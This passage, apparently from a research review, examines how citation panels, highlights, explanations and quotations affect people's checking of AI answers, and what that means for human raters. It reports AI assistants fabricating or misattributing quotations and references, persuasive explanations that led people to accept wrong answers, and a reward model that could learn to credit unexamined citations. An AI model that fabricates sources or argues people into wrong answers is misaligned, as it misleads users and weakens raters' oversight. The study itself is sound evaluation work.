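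The evidence that hover cards and side panels help with different skills is weaker than it appears. The models compared each layout only with the collapsible list. For combining sources, the gain per citation was 0.07 with the side panel and 0.06 with hover cards, and only the side panel's gain was statistically significant. The two layouts may therefore have helped about equally. With three layouts and eight outcomes, some significant results could also have arisen by chance.

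The researchers also didn't control the number of citations, which depended on what participants asked and how long they continued. People who saw many citations may therefore have been keener or more thorough. The researchers adjusted for education, interest in the topic and other characteristics, but a questionnaire doesn't capture everything that makes someone persistent.

### Trust, and the limits of the experiment

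The layouts did not differ significantly in how much participants trusted the assistant, how transparent they found it or how confident they felt about their essays. He and Liu conclude that designers have a "safety zone" in which they can ask more of readers without losing their trust. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that trust was the same. When there were few citations, participants with the side panel also found the sources less useful than those with the collapsible list did. By the same calculation as before, the side panel's rating caught up at about 35 citations, more than most participants saw.

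As the number of citations grew, the workload of hover cards rose relative to that of the collapsible list. This makes sense if readers have to open each card separately, and it could be a burden for a rater who has to check every citation in a long answer.

An essay writer can ignore a doubtful claim and cite something else, but a rater has to reach a verdict on it. Participants also had to cite four sources and watch a video about how to use them, so they may have looked at sources more than ordinary users would.

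The scores measured the quality of the essays, not how well participants checked sources. The essays averaged only about 125 words, which left little room to weigh evidence or answer an objection. He and Liu cite earlier work in which a model scored such skills about as reliably as human experts, but they report no human scores for these essays. They also planted no false citations, so a participant who spotted a bad source could receive the same score as one who copied it into the essay.

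*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear list of sources with a canvas that spreads them out beside a summary. It found that layout can affect checking accuracy even when the evidence is the same.

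## Whether visible passages speed up checking and expose errors

Since 2023, several teams have tested whether seeing a source helps people catch wrong answers. They used answers already known to be right or wrong and showed different people different evidence. Most found that visible evidence saves time, but its effect on catching errors ranged from helpful to harmful.

### Full articles, retrieved paragraphs and explanations

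Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five entries: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers also prompted it for "plausible but incorrect answers" and mixed these in so that about 30% of the answers were wrong. One incorrect answer placed a study of the capercaillie, a Scottish bird, in Alberta, Canada.

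Participants clicked a button beside an answer to open its supporting information in a side panel. The researchers divided them into three groups of 54:

- One group saw the full article as a PDF, which they could search.
- Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer and the name of the entry, according to a standard search formula called BM25.
- The last group saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

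Only the first group could read the whole article.

| Average result | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer in seconds | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The paragraphs cut checking time by 28% and the explanations by 45%. Participants in both groups also reported a lower workload than those who had the full article. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and all three groups felt about equally sure of their judgments. Judged only on time and accuracy, the explanations would seem a good choice.

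### What overall accuracy hides

The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers as correct, although only about 70% were.

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. The reported averages are enough to separate them. Let p be the acceptance rate and a the accuracy, and let x and y be the shares of wrong and right answers that people accepted. Then:

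p = 0.7y + 0.3x

a = 0.7y + 0.3(1 − x)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes y, which leaves:

x = (p − a + 0.3) / 0.6

By this calculation, people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with the three paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. Irons and colleagues don't report these percentages, which are estimates because the 30% error rate is an average.

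The same calculation gives the number of mistakes each group would make in 100 answers, 30 of them wrong:

| Calculated from the reported averages | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| All mistakes | 14 | 17 | 19 |

The researchers' own analysis of the wrong answers, presented as a chart with statistical tests, supports this. The explanation group did much worse than the other two, by 1.2 standard deviations compared with the full-article group and 1.8 compared with the paragraph group.

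The paragraph group made slightly more mistakes than the full-article group, but most of them were rejections of right answers. A rejected right answer wastes time if someone has to check it again, whereas an accepted wrong answer stays in the dataset. The paragraphs also don't seem to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People accepted right answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones with either the paragraphs or the full article, but only 39 points more often with the explanations.

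Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the explanation group would have the highest accuracy, at 95%, compared with 90% for the full article and 84% for the paragraphs. But the explanation group would still miss 60% of the errors, and someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also score 95%.

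The times also need care because Irons and colleagues averaged them over correct judgments only. By the same calculation, about 85% of the explanation group's correct judgments were acceptances, compared with 71% of the paragraph group's. If people accept answers faster than they reject them, this difference makes checking with explanations look faster than it was. They also excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting information, so the results describe people who looked at the evidence.

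### Why the explanations misled people

The explanations were partly designed to persuade. The researchers gave the model the article and an answer, and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It sometimes wrote that the answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the same model, GPT-OSS 20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations.

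The 60% figure is therefore a fair estimate for explanations that mostly defend an answer. Asking the model to weigh the evidence on both sides might do less harm, and Irons and colleagues suggest testing this.

Participants did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the articles or paragraphs. But those who saw explanations trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the paragraph group. Irons and colleagues relate this to earlier research on automation, which found that machines tend to help when they gather information and create new risks when they also recommend a decision. The explanations included a verdict, which the paragraphs left to the reader.

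Explanations may mislead people less when the evidence is also on screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the system had judged wrongly. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Participants used the wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation that covered the system's uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

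The explanations reduced how much people read. Participants were more likely to open all the evidence without an explanation (83%) than in the two explanation groups (57% and 55%). The task made caution easy, because participants who doubted a verdict could choose "do more research" instead of calling it wrong.

### Answers that combine several facts

Irons and colleagues also split their results by type of answer. The answers for location and technology were short, single facts. The answers for threats, main finding and recommended actions were lists or summaries that drew on more of the article.

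The type of supporting information made no significant difference to accuracy on the short facts. On the longer answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

The explanation group accepted far more of the longer answers than the full-article group did, while the paragraph group accepted fewer. Irons and colleagues tentatively suggest that people rejected answers they couldn't fully check. One correct answer reported that feeding predators had reduced nest predation from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. If the three retrieved paragraphs included only the first result, a careful reader would have no basis for accepting the second.

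That is arguably the right response to missing evidence, but it means that some rejections occur because the search program failed. A button that opens the full article would let the reader resolve these cases. The researchers didn't test this combination because they kept the formats separate to compare them.

The wrong answers were also entirely made up. The false version of the capercaillie finding, for example, gave different results and numbers. A real extraction error might be a single missing qualifier, which would be harder to notice in any format.

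### Tracing a number to its place in a table

Evidence can be much smaller than a paragraph when the source is a table. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, in which a model refers to a data field instead of writing its value. In a report of a basketball game, for example, the model writes `visitor.city` and software fills in "Portland". The finished text looks ordinary, but each value keeps a link to its field. When a reader points at a number, the interface shows a short description of the statistic and highlights its cell in the table.

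The model can also write a calculation. For example, it can add the fields for a team's first two quarters to give the half-time score, and the reader can trace the total to both fields.

Three of the researchers checked these links in 20 game reports and found that more than 99.5% pointed to the right field. A simpler method, which searched the finished text for values that appeared in the data, was right only 35% to 46% of the time. Each game had about 644 fields, so the same number could appear in many of them, and matching the number alone could not show which field the sentence referred to.

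Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to decide whether game summaries agreed with the table. Each person judged two summaries with links and two without, and each summary had a 50% chance of containing a planted error. People averaged 2.50 minutes per summary without links and 1.98 minutes with them, about a fifth less time. They found errors equally often in both conditions, but with links they felt slightly more confident and found the task easier.

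The links didn't help people find more errors, which is a little surprising because the way the researchers planted the errors should have made them easy to spot. They replaced one field reference with another whose value was within two units of the original. In a practice example, the summary credited Stephen Curry with 38 points instead of 37, and the label showed that the 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage. Anyone who pointed at the number could have seen that the label didn't fit. Perhaps people didn't point at every number, or already found most of the errors by reading the table.

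Other errors would leave no such clue. A summary could link both scores correctly and still say that the losing team won. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a correct reference can be wrong.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to calculations on records of website visits. In one example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their shopping carts. Pointing at the figure opens a panel showing that the system selected mobile visitors from South Africa, found that 67.3% had added an item and 36% had checked out, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

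In the second experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 to +3. People who saw the calculation panel gave right statements an average of 2.79 and wrong ones −2.17. Those who saw no explanation rated the wrong statements slightly higher, at 1.63, than the right ones, at 1.11.

The size of that improvement is weak evidence about the panel itself, because the interface also marked every wrong claim, and the step that conflicted with it, in red. Participants only had to follow a warning that was always correct. A third group saw the code and its output without red marks, which is a better test of evidence alone. They rated right statements 2.40 and wrong ones 0.03, even though 16 of the 30 had little or no coding experience. Evidence that people had to interpret themselves still helped them tell right statements from wrong ones, though much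 less than the warnings did.

### Highlights that match the answer to the question

A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a language model writes before its final answer. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, developed Highlighted Chain of Thought to make this working easier to check. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the facts it selects as important, then writes its working with the same tags around the matching facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a fact in the working has the same colour as its source in the question.

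The evidence here is the question itself, which can include a long passage. The model learns the format from eight worked examples, in which tags mark the facts needed to answer the question.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic problems and questions about a passage were correct. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. The pool contained 120 answers, half of them wrong, and each student judged ten, with up to two minutes for each.

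| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in seconds | 47.26 | 62.38 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.83% | 72.21% |

People with highlights were 24% faster. They recognised more of the right answers, but they accepted about 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% without highlights.

The time limit may explain part of this pattern. If a participant ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgment of "incorrect". The group without highlights was slower, so this rule would lower its score on right answers and raise its score on wrong ones. Individual scores also varied a lot. A rough calculation from the reported spread, assuming two groups of similar size, suggests that the 6-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point loss on wrong answers probably isn't.

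Nguyen and colleagues report the two scores separately because models are usually right more than half the time. They estimate that highlights would raise people's overall accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across their benchmarks. Part of that estimated gain comes from the model answering more questions correctly when it uses the tags.

Based on the participants' scores alone, highlights would improve overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, accuracy would be 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without. But in every 100 answers, people would accept 4.5 wrong ones with highlights, compared with 2.8 without. A developer who wants to approve mostly good answers quickly might accept those extra errors, but highlights would be a poor choice for an evaluator whose job is to find the bad answers.

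### Why highlights save time and still let errors through

Much of the work in checking an answer is searching. A reader who sees "46-yard" in an answer has to find it in the passage before judging whether the answer uses it properly. Highlighting the figure in the same colour in both places removes the search. It also shows the reader, one number after another, that the answer's figures are in the source, and the reader can easily mistake this for confirmation of the conclusion.

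Participants accepted some wrong answers in which the mistakes were in the steps between the facts, where there was nothing to highlight. One problem asked how long a bank of fog would take to cross a city. The model used the right numbers and set up the right calculation, 17 × 241, but gave the result as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Another problem asked how much money someone still needed for a music festival, and the model did not subtract a youth club's contribution. Nguyen and colleagues note that the highlighted facts in that answer were correct.

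Highlights can also direct attention away from an error. One question was how many field goals a kicker had made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage described kicks of 46, 19 and 37 yards, but the model left the last one unhighlighted and answered two. The correct answer was three, but a reader who checked only the highlighted text would have found two kicks and agreed with the model.

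In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people solutions to school mathematics problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats. One format gave each quantity its own colour and showed the working one step at a time, next to the problem and a summary of its key numbers. It raised the error detection rate from 73.5% with ordinary text to 80.6%, and cut the average time from 64.7 to 60 seconds. Another format, which drew the solution as a diagram, raised the detection rate to 85.6% and cut the time to 57.9 seconds.

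Unlike participants in the other study, these participants had to identify the faulty step in a wrong solution, which makes it harder to approve the working just because its numbers look familiar. Nine in ten solutions in the pool were wrong, so anyone inclined to accept them would have scored badly, and participants may have become suspicious as they went along. Showing one step at a time may also have mattered more than the colours. The results of the two studies are compatible if highlights help people who are looking for a mistake and reassure people who are not.

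### Who chose the passage

Both the paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' experiment and the highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shortened the search for evidence. By the earlier calculation, people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with the paragraphs than with the full article, but highlights made people accept more of them. One likely reason for the difference is that a separate program chose the paragraphs, while the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights.

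When the same model writes the answer and highlights the evidence, one oversight can affect both. The model that missed the 37-yard field goal neither counted nor highlighted it. GopherCite had a related weakness, since it chose its quotation to support an answer it had already given.

A search program that ranks paragraphs by their wording doesn't rely on the model's interpretation of the source, so it can return a passage that contradicts the model's answer. One wrong answer in Irons and colleagues' study was that the scientists had used drones with thermal-imaging cameras. They had used camera traps, which take a picture when an animal moves. A search based on the wrong answer would look for the word "cameras" and would probably return a paragraph about the camera traps, which would show the reader the correction. For the invented location in Alberta, the program could find no real match,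 but the reader would at least see that none of its three paragraphs mentioned Canada.

SymGen falls between the two. The model chooses the field, but software supplies the value and the label, so the reader can notice when the model has chosen the wrong one.

None of these teams tested the two kinds of passage side by side, and comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence. The tasks were different, and three whole paragraphs provide more context than a few coloured phrases. Irons and colleagues also included the answer in the search, so retrieval wasn't fully independent of it. This favours paragraphs that resemble the answer, and in a longer document those might leave out a correction written in different words. A developer could run a second search using only the question and show both sets of results, but this would add reading for every answer.

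## Whether people look at the sources, and how citations change trust

Irons and colleagues' results are about people who looked at the evidence. In ordinary use people can ignore it, and the essay writers in He and Liu's experiment mostly ignored it.

People can use a citation as evidence by reading the source and judging the answer against it, which helps only if the source is relevant. They can also take the presence of a citation as a sign of quality and trust the answer more without looking at the source, so even an irrelevant citation can increase trust.

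### Citations as a sign of quality

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by giving some people citations unrelated to the answer. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations.

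Each citation was a number in brackets, and pointing at it showed a web address. A program found the addresses by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the program instead used addresses from other participants' questions.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one citation and five was not. The increases were small, at less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

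Ding and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations increased trust. In their main statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with none, and a rough calculation suggests that this could easily be due to chance.

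The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is puzzling because participants rarely checked the citations. They could discover that a citation was irrelevant only by pointing at it, and they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). If those answers accounted for the whole penalty, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly three points, but answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55.

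The people in the random group may simply have given lower ratings. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes both the differences between groups and the overall increase from citations look more certain than they are.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for the effect. In its preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta, and rated how well Theta justified its answers. When Theta gave a one-sentence answer with no sources, participants rated the justification 2.58 out of 7 for right answers and 2.81 for wrong ones. Adding three links raised the ratings to 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones.

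Participants opened a link for only about 28% of these answers. Across the whole experiment, they gave lower ratings for justification when they had opened a source, so reading the sources is unlikely to explain the increase. Participants also became more confident in their own answers when they saw links, including when Theta was wrong, and one called an answer without links "a red flag".

### Sources as evidence

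Kim and colleagues also measured whether people accepted Theta's answers. Each participant answered eight questions, and Theta was wrong on four. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The sources were real pages, relevant to the question and mostly accurate. Participants could open them but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

| Share of Theta's answers that people accepted | Answer only | With sources | With an explanation | With both |
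|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers, although the researchers don't list the 6-point increase as significant by itself.

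Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The wrong answers tended to sound more plausible because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. With sources, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but they still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

An explanation can also serve as evidence if it contains facts that expose the error. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

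When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and accepted the wrong one the other 63%. Those who had sources but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time, and those who had no sources were right 19.5%. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so reading them may not account for the whole difference.

### Why both results can be true

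Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even though people rarely looked at the citations. Kim and colleagues found that sources helped people reject wrong answers. These findings are compatible, partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. Ding and colleagues measured trust but not whether the answers were correct, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

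The results agree where the measures are similar. In the Theta experiment, the measures closest to a trust rating were confidence and ratings of justification. Sources raised both, even for wrong answers. A person can therefore find cited answers more convincing in general and still reject one after reading its source.

The quality of the sources also matters. In the Theta experiment, someone who opened a link would often find the correct answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it conflicted with the sources. Readers could not correct an answer this way from a random web address. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant pages or broken links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

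Neither experiment tested that possibility directly. Ding and colleagues varied the relevance of the citations but not the accuracy of the answers, while Kim and colleagues varied accuracy but not the quality of the sources. The most worrying combination is a wrong answer with an irrelevant citation, because the citation could reassure people without helping them find the error.

### How often people look

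Most people in these experiments looked at few sources or none. In the chatbot experiment, 42% of those who saw citations hovered over at least one during their ten questions. This included 59 of the 101 people with five citations and 24 of the 96 with one, though people with five may also have hovered over one by accident more often. Hovering showed only the source's address, so it was a much weaker check than reading the page.

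In the Theta experiment, people opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that had them. Most of the 308 participants either never opened a source (189 people) or opened one every time they could (45 people).

People checked sources much more often when they were being watched. Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to answer questions using ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a recorded video call. The participants checked the sources in 30 of the 47 cases where ChatGPT provided them. Some had asked ChatGPT for the sources, so their interest may explain part of the difference, along with being observed.

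*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a similar divide among 199 people who were free to use the whole web. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and the chatbot was wrong half the time. A button opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

Eighty-two people used ordinary websites, rather than chatbots or AI summaries, to check all six questions, and 63 used them to check none. But people almost never used the chatbot's citations. Every answer included working links, yet those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. That is roughly 20 visits across 1,194 answers, based on the average number of pages per question. A developer who counted only clicks on citations would conclude that almost nobody checked anything, although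 many people were searching for themselves.

These participants may have checked more than most people would. They had agreed to install a tracking extension, which put many others off, and the search button encouraged them to look.

### What makes people check

People in Yazan and colleagues' study were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to visit one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. The researchers treat this trust as an attitude people brought to the study, but they measured it after the questions, so the chatbot's performance may have influenced it.

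Ding and colleagues also report that trust decreased when people checked citations in their chatbot experiment, but this is a correlation, and low trust could have led people to check. Their study uses a theory from the philosopher Annette Baier that treats trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. On that view, people check because they already have doubts. Participants' ratings did not change significantly after they checked a citation, even when the citation was random.

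In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers using chatbots for their own work. The participants thought aloud for 30 minutes and then answered questions. They knew the study was about how people look for information, but not that it focused on checking.

Nine participants said they didn't trust these systems, but distrust didn't always lead them to check the answers. Six planned to check later, when they needed the information for their research, and the paper warns that they may never do so. Six noticed inaccuracies and ignored them, in one case because the difference between two versions of GPT-4 "kind of doesn't matter". People who knew a subject well often noticed small discrepancies that prompted them to check, while newcomers had less knowledge to compare the answer with.

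Seeing references reassured some of these researchers. One said "I like the look of that" when a list of academic references appeared. Others were suspicious because chatbots had invented references for them before. During the study, one participant received fabricated references in a convincing academic format.

A successful check could also discourage further checks. One participant looked up the second quotation in an answer, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and accepted the next two quotations without checking them. A developer might welcome this if the quotations are reliable, but one accurate quotation is weak evidence that the others are accurate.

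Effort was another obstacle to checking sources. The same participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and had to drop the word "theory" before the search worked. A link that opened at the passage would have avoided this. Visani Scozzi and colleagues could describe decisions about whether to check only when participants voiced them, so they probably missed many occasions when somebody read on without checking. They don't report how often participants checked.

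### Coloured cues beside quotations

If people decide what to check partly by instinct, an interface could direct them to the quotations most likely to be wrong. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tried this with 26 creative professionals developing stories about climate change. An AI assistant answered their questions from 162 documents and included quotations with numbered citations.

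Each participant worked for 20 minutes with a plain version and 20 minutes with a version that underlined the quotations in colour. Green meant a strong match with the source text, yellow a partial match and red a weak one. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at that passage.

| Average per participant | Plain version | Coloured version |
|---|---|---|
| Times pointing at a citation or underlined quotation | 3.46 | 21.35 |
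| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| Trust rating out of 7 | 4.58 | 5.11 |

The sixfold increase in pointing is less impressive than it looks because the plain version had no underlined quotations to point at. In the coloured version, these accounted for 525 of the 555 recorded hovers. Hovers on the numbered citations fell from about 90 in the plain version to 30 in the coloured one. The increase in opened documents was not statistically significant, although the study's abstract lists it among the results.

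The colours did influence where people looked. Among participants who used both kinds of citation, each yellow or red underline received an average of 3.24 hovers, compared with 0.86 for each green one. Xu and colleagues later reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotations and found 79 wrong, so the extra attention was well directed. The assistant had fabricated 37 of the 79 and attributed 36 to the wrong source.

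The rise in trust was statistically significant, but the study can't show whether it was justified, because Xu and colleagues did not measure whether participants caught errors. The colours may have raised trust without improving participants' judgment. They showed only whether the quoted words matched the document, so a green quotation could still fail to support the claim beside it. Some participants may have thought the colour rated the claim itself, and one said that seeing a confidence score of 100% increased their trust.

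### When checking doesn't help

Someone who checks an answer can still find a source that repeats the mistake. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, which helps explain this finding.

One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but when the chatbot was wrong, it answered Asian elephants. A similar 2006 study of elephants became better known, and several sources wrongly describe it as the first. A person who searched could easily find one of these sources and think it confirmed the chatbot's wrong answer.

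People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they weren't more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore be due more to the kind of people they are than to the second AI opinion.

Half the participants used a version of the chatbot with emojis and enthusiastic phrases, and they agreed with its wrong answers significantly more often than people who used the neutral version. They were no less likely to check, so frequent checking doesn't guarantee that people will weigh what they find impartially.

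### How far this applies to paid raters

None of these five studies tested trained raters. A developer can train and screen raters, mix in answers with known errors to see whether they notice, and require them to open the evidence before they give a verdict. These measures should make raters check more than ordinary users do.

Payment and basic screening don't seem to be enough to get people to open sources. Kim and colleagues recruited paid crowdworkers who had completed at least 100 tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more, yet 61% of them never opened one. The workers had little financial reason to check, since everyone received $3.75 regardless of how well they answered, and checking increased the time spent on a question from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. Raters who are paid a fixed amount per answer have a similar incentive to hurry.

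The GopherCite baselines described earlier provide some direct evidence that raters read the quotations, because they rarely approved an answer shown with a random sentence. Ordinary users' low click rates are therefore weak evidence about whether raters will read a passage that is already on the screen.

They are more informative about checks that the rater can skip. If a screen shows a quotation and links to the full page, a rater who is satisfied with the quotation has little reason to click. Raters may also stop checking after seeing many accurate quotations, as the researcher did who checked one quotation and accepted the next two. A rater may see hundreds of accurate quotations before one that misrepresents its source.

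Requiring raters to open every source would solve only part of this problem. People in the Theta experiment who opened a source voluntarily still accepted most of the wrong answers, and people who have to click may read less carefully than those who choose to. Liu and colleagues required raters to copy the supporting sentences, which is harder to do without reading. If copying added a minute to each judgment, 1,000 judgments would take about 17 more hours.

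Raters could also treat citations as a sign of quality, especially when choosing the better of two answers. If they give extra credit for citations they haven't examined, the reward model will learn to score citations highly whether or not they support the claims. Asking about each claim separately should reduce this effect, because the rater has to name a supporting passage or say that there isn't one.

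A developer could measure how citations affect trust by showing different raters the same answer with its real citation, with an irrelevant one, or with none. The difference in ratings between the real and irrelevant citations would show how much raters use the evidence. Any increase in ratings from no citation to an irrelevant one would show how much credit raters give an answer just for having a citation. GopherCite's baselines allowed only the first comparison, because every answer in them came with a quotation.

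## What a highlighted passage does not show

A rater can read every quotation carefully and still approve a false answer. GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, show how often this can happen.

Menick and colleagues had raters judge the answers on two screens. The first was GopherCite's usual screen, and the second replaced the quotation with two lists from the dataset, one of trusted correct answers and one of typical wrong ones, with the claim below them. When the question was what language all Latin Americans speak, the answer to judge was "Spanish", but according to the first list there is no such language. Raters then marked whether the answer was truthful (not wrong) and whether it was informative (an attempt to answer).

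| | Plausible and supported | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without quotations | Not tested | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 answers | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Only 22.4% of GopherCite's answers were truthful, so at least 36.9% had the raters' approval but were not truthful. That is more than three in five of the approved answers. The rate is probably much lower for ordinary questions.

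Requiring quotations didn't make the claims more truthful. On TruthfulQA, GopherCite's answers were truthful less often than Gopher's, probably because GopherCite almost always answered directly, and replies such as "I have no comment" count as truthful. The two systems gave answers that were both truthful and informative about equally often.

In the Red Bull and *Fahrenheit 451* examples, the quotations were genuine and the screen showed what was wrong with the answers. The first quotation included the word "slogan", and the second came from a page whose title was the novel's name. Raters had to judge whether each quotation supported the answer, and loosely, it did.

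GopherCite could correctly answer a question about a misconception when someone had written an article debunking it. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted a page debunking the 10% myth. Raters also outright rejected one joke claim, from a spoof guide to palm reading, that the lines on your hand mean "you are a heartless pig".

WebGPT did better on the same dataset, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attribute its lower rate of repeated misconceptions to its preference for reliable sources, which came from the search engine's filtering and their instructions to raters. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, its underlying model, GPT-3, predicted seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry. WebGPT had a different underlying model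 and different raters from the system discussed above, so the gap in their scores isn't a measure of how much the reliability ratings helped.

### Interested sources and dropped qualifiers

GopherCite used whatever pages the search engine returned. When asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from, it answered "the pristine, cold waters of the Pacific off the coast of Alaska". Its source was a page that begins "Our sockeye salmon are 100% wild", evidently written by a fish seller. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. The answer may well be true of that seller's salmon, but it uses advertising language ("pristine") and omits that people also catch wild sockeye in Canada and Russia.

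Menick and colleagues suggest having other AI systems help the rater judge each source. Nakano and colleagues suggest training on questions chosen to lead the system to bad sources, while paying close attention to how raters score reliability. Neither team tested its proposal.

Context can be lost when a passage is quoted from a page or when a claim is drawn from the quotation. One ELI5 question was whether microwave ovens destroy nutrients. According to the page GopherCite quoted, microwaving might help food retain nutrients "in some cases." GopherCite's answer left out that qualifier, and raters approved it. They could have caught the omission because the qualifier was on the screen rather than elsewhere on the page.

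Showing the sentences on either side of a quotation easily reveals a nearby qualifier that the quotation leaves out. It doesn't help when a condition appears ten pages earlier, or when a passage's meaning depends on the whole work being fiction.

### Cherry-picked evidence and contested claims

Cherry-picking is hard to notice because everything on the screen can be accurate. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a real study whose results several other studies have failed to replicate. The quoted words match the source and support the claim, so a rater would have to know about the other studies, or look for them, to see the problem.

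Contested claims pose a similar problem, but there is no established fact to correct them. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a sentence describing it as a Roman Catholic church and a listed monument. Raters judged that the quotation did not support the answer. They would presumably have accepted the answer with a quotation from a guidebook that called the cathedral the city's most famous building, and they would presumably also have accepted the old parliament if another guidebook had called it that. Either quotation would make an opinion look like a settled answer.

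Menick and colleagues add that presenting a majority view as fact is a related failure. They think an opposing model could point out that a claim is contentious, but that a proper solution will need research into both the social and technical sides of the problem. Combining ratings by majority vote, as is usual, may make the problem worse because it removes raters' disagreement from the data.

A question can bias which evidence is quoted in the answer. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT usually accepted a question's assumptions and seemed to be influenced by its stance. Someone who asks why a treatment works may therefore get quotations from people who think it does.

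### When one quotation isn't enough

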